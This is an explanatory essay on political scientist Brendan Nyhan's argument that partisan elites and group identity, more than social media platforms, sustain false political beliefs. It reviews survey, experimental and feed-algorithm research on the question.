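# Brendan Nyhan's argument that elites and group identity, more than platforms, drive false political beliefs

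## What Nyhan claims, and what he means by a misperception

Brendan Nyhan is a political scientist at Dartmouth College who studies why people hold false beliefs about politics, science and health, and why they keep them despite contrary evidence. In a series of papers, some written with colleagues, he has argued that the most damaging of these beliefs come from loyalty to a group, usually a political party, and from the claims that politicians and partisan media make to people with that loyalty. He gives online platforms such as Facebook and YouTube a smaller role than most public debate does, though he does not treat them as harmless.

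*Facts and Myths about Misperceptions*, which Nyhan published in 2020, begins with a claim about Barack Obama's health care bill. On August 7, 2009, Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president the year before, wrote on Facebook that her parents or her baby with Down syndrome would have to stand before Obama's "death panel", where bureaucrats would decide whether they were worthy of care. The bill contained no such panel. News outlets repeated the claim, and it spread further through congressional town-hall meetings. Within two weeks, 86 percent of Americans told pollsters they had heard a lot or a little about it. Three in ten believed it, including 47 percent of Republicans. Republicans who thought they knew the plan well were more likely to believe the claim than those who did not.

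The bill actually proposed that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, pay doctors for voluntary conversations about end-of-life care. The idea had once had bipartisan support. Legislators removed the provision to avoid inflaming the issue further, and the rest of the bill became law in 2010. An attempt to restore the payment by regulation collapsed in 2011 amid more controversy, as Flynn, Nyhan and Reifler recount in *The Nature and Origins of Misperceptions* (2017). The Obama administration adopted the payment in 2015.

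Nyhan is careful about how much he concludes from the case. Nobody can rerun the debate without the claim, and if "death panels" had failed to catch on, opponents of the bill might have promoted some other falsehood instead. It is also hard to separate the influence of elites from that of platforms in this case, because Palin made the claim in a Facebook post. A politician as famous as Palin would probably have made the news wherever she made the claim, but that can't be established from this episode.

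### The terms

Nyhan defines a misperception as belief in a factual claim that is either false, such as that Osama bin Laden is still alive, or unsupported by convincing and systematic evidence, such as that vaccines cause autism. He includes unsupported claims because a hidden conspiracy is almost impossible to disprove directly, so a strict test of falsity would exclude most conspiracy theories. The belief that American troops found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq after the 2003 invasion is plainly false. Flynn and colleagues also count as a misperception the belief that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed such weapons just before the invasion, because it contradicts the best available evidence. Their standard is the evidence in the public domain, which can change, and they warn that rumours and conspiracy theories sometimes turn out to be true. Applying the standard also takes some judgement,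 because evidence varies in strength. The evidence that humans are warming the climate, for example, is far firmer than most findings about diet.

Nyhan uses "misinformation" to mean a false or unsupported claim that helps create a misperception, whatever the speaker's intent. He avoids "lie" and "disinformation" because outsiders can rarely tell what a speaker believed, and he points out that nobody knows whether Palin believed her "death panel" claim.

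Flynn and colleagues also distinguish misinformed people, who hold a wrong belief about a factual question, often confidently, from uninformed people, who hold no belief about it. They take this distinction from the political scientist James Kuklinski and his co-authors. It matters for two old defences of democracy against the charge that voters know very little. One is that people who are aware of their ignorance can follow a shortcut, such as the endorsement of an interest group they trust. The other is that random errors cancel out across millions of voters. Neither defence works well when many people are confidently wrong in the same direction, because they see no need for a shortcut and their errors don't cancel out.

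By elites Nyhan means politicians, pundits, partisan media and organised political groups whose statements reach a large audience. An elite cue is a signal from one of them about what people on their side believe. Group identity is a person's sense of belonging to a group, and in American politics the most important group is the party. Directionally motivated reasoning means handling evidence so as to reach a preferred conclusion, rather than trying to reach an accurate one. Flynn and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person buying a refrigerator, who mostly wants to know which model works best, and a devoted sports fan, who judges a foul differently depending on which team committed it. They think people usually reason directionally about politics, though how strongly they do so varies with the person and the setting.

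### The thesis and its limits

Nyhan argued in 2020 that many of the most destructive misperceptions arise where people have weak incentives to be right and strong motives to believe whatever fits a group identity such as partisanship. Elites often exploit this by creating and amplifying false claims to influence elections and policy. In the health care case, a voter who is wrong about a clause in a bill suffers almost no personal consequences from the error, but gets some comfort from agreeing with their own side.

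Nyhan makes this claim only about "many of the most destructive" misperceptions. In a YouGov poll of December 2016 that he cites, 62 percent of Donald Trump's supporters endorsed the baseless claim that millions of people had voted illegally, compared with 25 percent of Hillary Clinton's. Fifty percent of Clinton voters and 9 percent of Trump voters endorsed the false claim that Russia had tampered with vote tallies. But in the same poll, 17 percent of Clinton's supporters and 15 percent of Trump's said that the US government had helped to plan the September 11 attacks, a belief that no party or prominent politician backed. Surveys probably make misperceptions look more partisan than they are, because pollsters mostly ask about the controversial ones. Nyhan also thinks that limits of attention and thought play an important role. People tend to accept what they hear unless they make an effort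 to resist it, and repetition makes a claim feel truer.

Nyhan also holds social media partly responsible, naming it alongside political elites as a source of false claims. He cites an estimate that online rumours in 2008 raised the share of Americans who believed Obama was a Muslim by 4 to 8 percentage points, and he argues that social media let polarised politicians reach sympathetic audiences cheaply and without going through an editor. His remedies include changes to platforms' algorithms, media literacy teaching, fact-checks, and reputational penalties for politicians who repeat falsehoods.

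Nyhan rejects the idea of a "post-truth" era because it implies an earlier time when facts governed political debate, which he considers fictitious. Belief in a conspiracy to kill John F. Kennedy was already widespread by the late 1960s, and the historian Richard Hofstadter traced a "paranoid style" in American politics back to the country's founding. Nyhan writes that no systematic evidence shows misperceptions are more common now than they used to be. A year later he noted that researchers have no systematic census of misperceptions and no measures of their prevalence over time. Without that data, researchers can neither show a rise nor rule one out. Nyhan accepts that false claims now travel faster and can find receptive audiences more easily, but he worries that alarm about "fake news" encourages bad law, citing Kenya, which made publishing false information a crime.

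Nyhan's emphasis has shifted over the years. In 2017, he, D.J. Flynn and Jason Reifler traced political misperceptions mainly to directionally motivated reasoning and complained that scholars had paid relatively little attention to elites and the media. In 2020, he considered the public's motives alongside the supply of false claims. In his 2021 paper, *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, he argued that cues from elites are a main reason false beliefs last, along with the fading of corrections, and played down the idea that corrections strengthen the beliefs they target. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, which he wrote in 2024 with Ceren Budak, David Rothschild, Emily Thorson and Duncan Watts, found that public claims about platforms overstate both how much false content people see and how far algorithms are to blame for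 it.

So the role of elites went from being mostly a call for research in 2017 to one of the main explanations by 2021. The 2024 paper has a narrower scope than its reputation suggests. Budak and colleagues deal with exposure to false and inflammatory content and leave aside other possible harms of social media, such as harm to mental health. They say that algorithms can have important effects, and they call for platforms to be held accountable for the false and extreme content that small groups consume heavily. They expect the problem to be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is much less research.

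### Do survey answers show real beliefs?

Almost everything known about misperceptions comes from surveys, and people don't necessarily believe the answers they give. A Republican who tells a pollster that Obama is a Muslim may believe it, or may just want to disparage Obama. Political scientists call it expressive responding, or partisan cheerleading, when people choose an answer to show support for their side. If most reported misperceptions were expressive, the false beliefs Nyhan tries to explain would barely exist. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) notes that some scholars have taken this possibility as "good news for democracy", because people who knowingly give a pollster a wrong answer can still act on the right one.

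Some answers are certainly insincere. When researchers showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Obama's 2009 inauguration and Trump's in 2017, respondents broadly agreed that Obama's was larger. When the same photographs were labelled, some Trump supporters picked Trump's. Other respondents are joking. Of those who said they believed that Senator Ted Cruz was the Zodiac killer, a murderer of the 1960s, half or more either admitted to trolling or gave implausible answers elsewhere in the survey. People can also form a belief on the spot when asked about it. In one poll, a third of Americans agreed that the government was covering up the "North Dakota crash", an event the pollsters had invented.

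Researchers usually test for cheerleading by paying people for correct answers, because partisans who know the correct answer but are holding it back should then give it. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, and Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) each ran two such experiments. The rewards were small, between ten cents and two dollars per correct answer or a better chance in a $200 lottery, but both teams found that the rewards cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gulf in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

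Nyhan and his co-authors read these results differently, and they have a point. If people had been concealing what they knew, payment should have made their answers more accurate as well as less partisan, but accuracy improved only partially and inconsistently. Bullock and colleagues also paid people for saying "don't know", and many took the money, which looks more like they had been guessing than lying. Many of the questions asked for figures that few people know, such as the share of federal spending that goes to the military. People who don't know the answer will naturally lean on party loyalty until they are given a reason to think harder, which researchers call congenial inference. On this reading, unpaid answers may be the better guide to political life, where nobody pays voters for accuracy.

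The gap shrinks less when the questions concern prominent disputes. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) offered people fifty cents per correct answer to these questions and let them look for information before they replied. About two thirds of the partisan gap remained. Adam Berinsky tried rewards other than money, including a survey five minutes shorter for people who did not endorse a false claim. He found no effect on the beliefs that Obama is a Muslim or that the Bush administration assisted or allowed the September 11 attacks. Flynn and colleagues concede that such a null result cannot prove sincerity, though it is hard to see why a bored respondent who did not believe the claim would turn down a shorter survey.

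Behaviour offers another check, since acting on a belief demands more of people than answering a question. Americans express more trust in vaccines when their own party holds the presidency, and after Obama took office, California's vaccination exemption rate rose more in Republican school districts than in Democratic ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Republicans rated the threat as less severe than Democrats did. When respondents were offered lottery prizes for accuracy, the partisan gap in their predictions of case numbers stayed as wide or grew slightly. Mobile phone data showed a matching difference in how much people moved about in Republican and Democratic counties. *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* reports a July 2020 survey in which disagreements about the virus likewise persisted when wrong answers cost respondents money.

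This evidence counts against the view that partisans don't mean what they say in surveys. It is weaker evidence that any particular misperception drove the behaviour. The vaccination and movement figures describe districts and counties, so we can't be sure that the parents who sought exemptions were the ones who would have given a false answer in a survey. Distrust of a government run by the other party could also keep a family from vaccinating, even if they held no specific false belief about vaccines.

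Later work has narrowed the range of estimates but has not ended the argument. John Bullock and Gabriel Lenz's *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019) concluded that divergent answers often do not reflect sincere, considered differences of belief, but that it is hard to say what they do reflect. Graham's *Partisan Expressive Responding* (2026) reanalysed 44 studies covering 242 questions and found that treatments meant to discourage expressive answers shrink measured partisan bias by about a quarter on average. Strong partisans and the highly educated did not react more than other people, although both the cheerleading and congenial inference accounts predict that they should.

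The average combines topics with very different results. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, found that paying people for accuracy around the 2024 election cut the partisan gap in inflation expectations by about 70 percent. But Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, described a study of the same period which suggests that partisan views of the economy after that election may well be sincere. The contrast may arise partly because most people have to make up an inflation forecast when asked.

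For the beliefs that worry Nyhan most, it may be better to ask how firmly people hold them. Graham and Yair (2023) studied the claim that fraud cost Trump the 2020 election and found limited evidence of expressive responding among those who endorsed it. But only about half of the endorsers were confident that it was true. The rest thought it was probably true but were guessing. The confident half kept their view over time, which is unusual for survey measures of misperceptions. A poll that reports only how many people agree with a claim counts both groups as believers.

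## The case for elites and group identity, and its rivals

If many people who endorse a prominent false claim really believe it, we need to explain how they came to believe it and why they still do. Nyhan spreads his explanation across several papers, but its parts form a chain of five steps.

False political beliefs start with someone who has a reason to make a false claim. Politicians want to win elections and policy fights, and Nyhan thinks their incentives are clear now that the parties in Congress are far apart and their voters increasingly dislike each other. Money is also an incentive for talk radio and cable hosts, who hold their audiences by enraging them. Michael Moore's documentaries made a great deal of money from liberals who opposed George W. Bush, partly through inaccuracies and innuendo.

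Next, the claim becomes attached to a party. Opponents of climate policy, for example, often also denied that the climate was changing. In 2021 Nyhan worried that genetically modified food could become a partisan issue too. Most Americans doubt that it is safe, despite a scientific consensus that it is, and Democrats and Republicans don't consistently differ on the question. But the activists who campaign for labelling are mostly Democrats and liberals. If they win over allied politicians, the other party may oppose them, and beliefs about safety could then split by party.

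In the third step, people who follow politics closely learn which belief goes with their side. In the fourth, they accept evidence that suits that belief and argue against evidence that doesn't. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) explains why this can make sense for an individual. One person's opinion about global warming has no effect on the climate, but a person whose opinion conflicts with that of friends and neighbours can lose trust, standing and even work. Some leaders exploit this pressure. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky told the Harvard Gazette (2022) that skilled demagogues demand that loyalists show support by embracing a lie, until accepting it becomes a "signifier of tribal identity".

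The last step in the argument is that the belief survives because politicians and friendly media keep repeating the claim. Most people see a correction once, if at all, and its effect fades.

### Climate change and the birth certificate

Climate change is Nyhan's main example of the early steps. In the 1990s, before the issue became partisan, American conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about it. Conservative elites and Republican officials then began denying climate change more often and more prominently, and the public divided. Democrats and Republicans know about the same amount of science, so ignorance of science can't explain the division. Conservative Republicans who know more science are also better informed about what climate scientists think, but they don't agree with those scientists. The political scientist Michael Tesler found that denial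 is greatest among conservatives with high political interest and education. Nyhan considers messages from elites the most plausible explanation, since these conservatives are the most likely to have heard such messages.

The timing and pattern fit the elite explanation, but the evidence is correlational. Well-educated, politically engaged conservatives may also have firmer views about regulation, and some could have worked out for themselves which answer they preferred.

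The later steps are easier to see in the "birther" myth, the false claim that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. In April 2011, Obama released his long-form birth certificate from Hawaii. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the country rose immediately, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. This relapse is a useful case for Nyhan because evidence against a false claim is rarely so definitive. Donald Trump, who had promoted the myth, disavowed it in the autumn of 2016, which seems to have reduced belief in it. That December, 36 percent of Americans still told YouGov that Obama was born in Kenya.

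These polls can't separate the effect of repeated cues from ordinary forgetting. In a 2012 election survey, belief in the myth was also closely associated with racial resentment among white Americans. Some of them may have drifted back to believing it without any politician's encouragement.

### Experiments on elite cues

Experiments can isolate the influence of a politician's name. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, showed people true and false statements that Trump had made, with or without his name attached. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' average belief in the false statements was about 4.5 without his name and about 6 with it, PsyPost reported. Democrats' belief in his true statements, by contrast, fell from about 7 to about 6 when his name was attached. Fact-checks improved people's accuracy, but the improvement had partly faded a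 week later, and it faded more for statements carrying Trump's name. The source of the correction made relatively little difference.

A cue from a politician changes what people say they believe, at least for the length of a survey. Swire and colleagues think people use political figures as a shortcut for judging what is true, which someone could do in good faith. They don't conclude that people were defending their group.

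Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, tested whether division between the parties makes such cues stronger. In two experiments, on immigration and on drilling for oil and gas, participants read arguments for or against a proposal. The researchers told some participants that the parties were united on opposite sides, and others that each party had members on both sides. According to Flynn and colleagues, people who read about united parties moved towards their own party's position whichever kinds of argument they had read. This supports Nyhan's view that polarised elites make partisan loyalty count for more. But the experiments measured opinions of policy, and a voter can reasonably defer to a party on policy without believing anything false.

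The most realistic test studied people watching television at home. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, the conservative cable channel, and very little of its rival CNN. They recruited 763 regular Fox viewers who were willing to watch something else. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the researchers paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN and did not pay the other 459. The experiment ran for four weeks in September 2020, and the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. The researchers quizzed this group on the programmes to check that they were watching, and participants answered an average of 12.4 of 15 questions correctly, Broockman and Kalla told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

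The CNN viewers were less likely than the control group to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, or that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot more police officers if Joe Biden won. Their rating of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale, but the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that their views on policing, race and climate change barely moved. Two months after the payments stopped, most participants had gone back to Fox and the changes had faded.

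This result supports Nyhan's argument about elites, since it shows that partisan media sustain particular beliefs, which weaken when viewers get different news. But it complicates his argument about group identity, because the participants were overwhelmingly strong conservatives with a low opinion of CNN. If such people habitually argued away unwelcome information, they should have learned very little from it, yet they learned quite a lot. Broockman and Kalla also stress that Fox barely reported how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries. Some of what viewers got wrong therefore came from omission, which gets less attention in Nyhan's account than false claims do.

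Nyhan cited the study in an interview with the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure as evidence against a "maximalist view" of Fox's influence, and said the researchers had paid viewers to turn Fox off for a month. That description isn't quite right, because the researchers paid people to watch CNN and, in a passage that Truth or Fiction quotes, said they had not told participants to avoid Fox. Participants did watch less Fox, but the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if they had watched none.

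### The backfire effect and what replaced it

Nyhan also helped develop a different and much more famous explanation of why false beliefs last. In 2005 and 2006, he and Jason Reifler ran five experiments with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read realistic news articles in which a prominent politician made a dubious claim on a topic such as the Iraq war or stem cell research. Some versions included a passage debunking the claim. In two of the five experiments, the students most inclined to believe the claim believed it more strongly after reading the correction. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect when they published the results in 2010.

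The idea spread further than the evidence supported. ABC News told its audience that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs, and others took the study to mean that all corrections do harm, although the other three experiments had found no backfire. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later looked for the effect in numerous experiments and didn't find it. When Nyhan and Reifler joined them to test a correction of a Trump claim about crime, the correction made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported. In 2017 Flynn and colleagues still thought backfire effects were most likely on highly charged issues. By 2020 Nyhan was calling his original finding "anomalous".

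In his 2021 paper, Nyhan offers several reasons why the myths persist even if corrections work. Corrections undo only part of the damage, even when researchers measure beliefs immediately afterwards. They also tend not to reach the people who need them. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3 percent of Americans who read a debunked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check of it. A correction's effect also often fades, while congenial messages from politicians and partisan media continue.

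The evidence for these reasons varies in strength. Researchers have found in experiments that the effects of corrections fade, and in browsing data that corrections are poorly targeted. The claim that elite cues then overwhelm what remains of the effect is plausible, but it is more of an inference from cases such as the birth certificate, and Nyhan asks for more research on it.

### Do people reason towards their side's answer?

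The fourth step, in which people bend evidence to suit their group, has attracted a lot of criticism. Its best-known support comes from an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, who gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results and asked what it showed. Some people were told the table came from a trial of a skin cream, and others that it compared cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, but the numbers were the same. The researchers swapped the column headings at random, so the right answer was sometimes that the cream or the ban worked and sometimes that it made things worse.

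The table is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. These figures favour gun control, because crime rose in 75 percent of the cities with it and 84 percent of those without. A reader who compares only 223 with 107 could easily conclude that gun control increases crime.

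In Kahan's experiment, 59 percent of people got the answer wrong. Liberals and conservatives did about equally well on the skin cream question. On the gun ban question, people did better when the right answer suited their politics. The difference was about 25 percentage points among people with weak number skills and about 45 among those with strong number skills. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people worked through the numbers only when the easy answer was unwelcome.

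This second finding, that ability makes the bias worse, has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters blamed small, unrepresentative samples, and a guest post on Kahan's website, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether one early failure was a fair test. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans on five issues, including gun control, after checking with one of the original researchers that the sample would meet the objection. People with better number skills were more accurate by about the same amount whether or not the answer suited their side.

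The simpler finding held up, though the effect was much smaller than Kahan reported. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their political identity. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found that people favour climate evidence that suits their views, but its result on whether number skills affect the direction of the bias was inconclusive.

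Losing the finding about ability may weaken Nyhan's argument less than it seems. He and his co-authors had used it to help explain why well-informed partisans are often the most divided. But Tesler's explanation for educated conservatives who deny climate change is that they have heard more of what their leaders say, which doesn't require them to be especially good at twisting evidence.

A deeper objection is that different prior beliefs can produce the same pattern as motivated reasoning, as James Druckman and Mary McGrath, and separately Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, point out. People may not be distorting the evidence at all. Suppose two people read a study whose result is twice as likely if gun bans reduce crime as if they don't. One began 80 percent sure that bans work and the other 20 percent sure. The rules of probability would move them to about 89 and 33 percent. Both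 would have responded correctly to the evidence, yet they would still disagree almost as much as before. The sceptic might also reasonably doubt the quality of a study with such a surprising result.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by controlling for what participants already believed about each topic. Prior beliefs mattered, by about 6 points, but the effect of political identity only fell from 9.3 points to 8.1. Surveys measure prior beliefs roughly, so those beliefs could still account for some of the remaining effect. Even so, identity seems to have some effect of its own. Nyhan also allows, independently of this experiment, that elites may shape what people believe before they see the evidence. People who then weigh the evidence sensibly would still hold on to false beliefs. This keeps the chain intact, but with elites explaining more of the false beliefs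 and the wish to believe explaining less.

Other researchers argue that people believe false things mainly because they don't stop to think. In work that Nyhan cites, Pennycook and Rand gave 3,400 people a short test of questions with tempting wrong answers, and those who did better were better at telling false news from real news. Asking people to judge whether a headline was accurate made them less willing to share false headlines afterwards. Repetition can also mislead people who have no stake in the answer. Students were more likely to accept the false claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth if they had seen it before.

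Nyhan accepts that inattention matters, but he doubts that findings about headlines carry over to famous disputes. A headline contains little information, so people judge it quickly. A well-known controversy may make them think hard, especially if they want to escape an unwelcome conclusion. Inattention seems to explain belief in a made-up headline better than it explains educated conservatives' rejection of climate science. An explanation based on inattention also leaves elites with plenty of influence, since repetition makes a claim familiar and few people can reach as many listeners as a party leader.

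Experiments have tested some steps in Nyhan's argument much better than others. Researchers have randomly varied who a claim is attributed to, the news people watch, the corrections they read and the political implications of the evidence they see. They rely on correlations and case histories to study how a claim becomes attached to a party and how attentive followers absorb it over the years. None of these experiments follows a single claim from a politician's speech to a lasting belief.

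### Raising the cost of false claims

If politicians and partisan media sustain false beliefs, informing the public through individual fact-checks won't be enough. Nyhan wants more effort to go into changing what elites say, which he calls an "intermediary-focused approach". He suggests publishing statistics on how often a politician has made false statements, because these damage a reputation more than a single fact-check does. He also wants broadcasters to check claims live, and reporters to stop balancing experts against partisan opponents when the evidence is settled.

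Nyhan and Reifler tested this kind of pressure before the 2012 election by sending messages to a random selection of state legislators in nine states. The messages warned of the political damage they risked if fact-checkers caught them making false claims. Fact-checkers and others were then less likely to publicly question these legislators' claims than those of legislators who weren't warned. Because the selection was random, the warning probably caused the difference.

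But the experiment counted public challenges, which are only a rough guide to how many false things a legislator says. A legislator could draw fewer challenges by being more careful, or just by speaking less often or more vaguely. The experiment also does not show whether voters ended up with fewer false beliefs.

National leaders may be harder to deter. When Nyhan, Reifler and their colleagues showed people a fact-check of Trump during the 2016 campaign, it corrected their beliefs about crime but had no measurable effect on their support for him. Swire and colleagues likewise concluded that people don't necessarily insist on truthfulness before supporting a candidate. Lewandowsky is more pessimistic in the Harvard Gazette, because he thinks a populist's lies can become "a signal of authenticity" to followers. A fact-checker's public rebuke might do such a politician no harm.

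Nyhan expects criticism of politicians to work better when it comes from their own side. On climate change, he suggests giving more prominence to people such as Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical climate scientist, and Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman who became a climate activist. He also points to gay marriage. National Republican politicians largely stopped campaigning against it, and dropped their unsupported claims about its harms. The share of Americans who thought it would undermine the traditional family fell from 56 percent in 2003 to 46 percent in 2013. But gay marriage was already becoming more popular when those politicians went quiet, so they may have been following public opinion rather than leading it.

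## The dispute over platforms and algorithms

Public debate about false beliefs tends to start with platforms rather than politicians. Budak and colleagues (2024) reject three beliefs common in that debate: that the average person sees a lot of false and inflammatory content online, that algorithms are largely responsible, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation.

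### How much false content people see

Americans estimate that 65 percent of the news they see on social media is misinformation, but the measured figures are much lower. During the 2016 presidential campaign, untrustworthy sources made up 6.7 percent of the political links people saw on Twitter (now X). Fake news websites account for about 0.1 percent of Americans' media diet, which includes television.

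Exposure is also very uneven. One percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of the exposures to links from dubious websites during and just after the 2016 campaign. On YouTube, 6.3 percent of users accounted for 79.8 percent of the exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. The typical user therefore sees even less of this content than the averages suggest.

Budak and colleagues complain that alarming statistics often come without a denominator. In 2020, for example, the New York Times reported that a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden had been viewed more than 17 million times on social media. Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the United States in the first quarter of 2023 had 776.3 million views, or 0.04 percent of all views there. Those figures imply a total of about 1.9 trillion views in three months, of which 17 million would be about nine in every million.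 Even this overstates the video's share of Facebook views, because the 17 million covered several platforms and only hundreds of thousands were on Facebook.

A tiny share of views can still do harm, though. The 1.9 trillion includes family photographs and recipes, which do nothing to correct a false impression of Biden. The share doesn't show whether 17 million people watched once or a much smaller group watched repeatedly. And a claim that moves a few people to violence matters however small its share of views. David Rothschild, one of the paper's authors, accepts in the University of Pennsylvania's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Misinformation Online* that rare misinformation can have a large impact. He objects to people citing big absolute numbers as if they showed that much of what we see is false.

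The most complete figures come from Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, who had data on every active American adult on the two platforms. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, summarizes their results in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Sources that repeatedly published falsehoods supplied 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1 percent of what the median Instagram user saw. About 23 percent of Facebook users received nearly 80 percent of this content, so exposure was much less concentrated than on Twitter. That 23 percent is 53 million accounts, a much larger group than the "narrow fringe" Budak and colleagues described. Untrustworthy sources supplied about 60 percent of the political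 and social content that a narrower group, the most exposed 2.5 percent, saw from pages and groups.

These figures depend on what fact-checkers caught. Facebook's partners published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020, although software then applied such verdicts to far more posts. A source the fact-checkers never caught counted as trustworthy. The error can also go the other way, because an untrustworthy source publishes plenty of true things.

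### Whether algorithms lead people to it

Budak and colleagues think people who consume a lot of extreme content mostly seek it out. Only 0.4 percent of YouTube's recommendations led users to videos from extremist channels. In an earlier period, 41 percent of views of far-right videos came after someone followed a link from outside YouTube. People who watched extremist channels were also more likely to have expressed strong sexist or racial resentment beforehand. In Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024), Rothschild said that people who arrive for baking videos and end up on Nazi websites are "very, very rare".

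In another test, researchers trained bots on real people's YouTube histories and had them follow the site's recommendations. The bots watched less partisan material than the people did. But Budak and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate what people want from what an algorithm has led them to want, because recommendations respond to past viewing, which earlier recommendations may have influenced. They also say that the problem with recommendations may have been worse before YouTube made changes in 2019, so figures from 2020 could make the older system look better than it was.

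### The experiments with Meta

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by changing the feeds of people chosen at random. During the 2020 election, academics did this with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Their first three feed experiments each lasted three months and involved more than 20,000 consenting users.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranked feed with one that put the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In a companion experiment, the team removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. People saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news, but their opinions stayed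 the same. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut what people saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. They found no measurable effect on hostility towards the other party or on belief in false claims.

In the 2026 study, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested Nyhan's argument more directly. For three months, they removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users, which reduced exposure to these sources in the feeds by about 70 percent. They measured ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims and the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and found no measurable effect on any of them. They also found none among people who had seen a lot of this content before, though the estimates for that group are less precise.

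This is good evidence that removing a source from someone's feed won't quickly change their beliefs, but weaker evidence that the source never influenced them. The typical change to a feed was small, about three posts out of 250 a day on Facebook, and participants could have formed their beliefs years earlier. They had also volunteered, so they may have differed from other users.

Meta was also changing its ranking while the experiments ran. Around election day it introduced 63 emergency measures, many meant to limit false claims about voter fraud, so people in the comparison groups weren't seeing the normal feed. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used another Facebook dataset and found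 that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the 40.9 percent, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but had not reported that the system changed partway through.

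The criticism weakens the finding about exposure more than the finding about attitudes. If the measures reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, they widened the gap in such content between the two groups, and the groups' attitudes still didn't diverge. The criticism also suggests that Meta can considerably reduce exposure to untrustworthy news when it chooses to, which makes it harder to argue that exposure depends only on what users want.

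Some critics distrust research that academics conduct with Meta. Twelve of the 2026 study's 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* argues that Meta's internal documents about polarisation, misinformation and the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 are "far more compelling" than the experiments. Such documents can reveal what managers knew and what they ignored, but they are less useful for measuring how much a feed changed people's beliefs, because that requires a comparison group.

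### Newer evidence from X and elsewhere

Magdalena Wojcieszak, an academic on the Meta project, said in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that changes to platforms' algorithms have a huge effect on what people see but don't influence their political opinions. That is a fair summary of the Meta experiments, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that X's algorithm did affect users' political opinions.

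The researchers worked without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 of them. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on several questions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

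X's ranked feed contained more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations than its chronological feed. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Someone who already follows such accounts will keep seeing their posts after the algorithm is off, which may be why turning off Facebook's algorithm seemed to have no effect. This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Only 24 percent of participants in the X study had been using the chronological feed, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Facebook's algorithm may never have favoured one side the way X's did.

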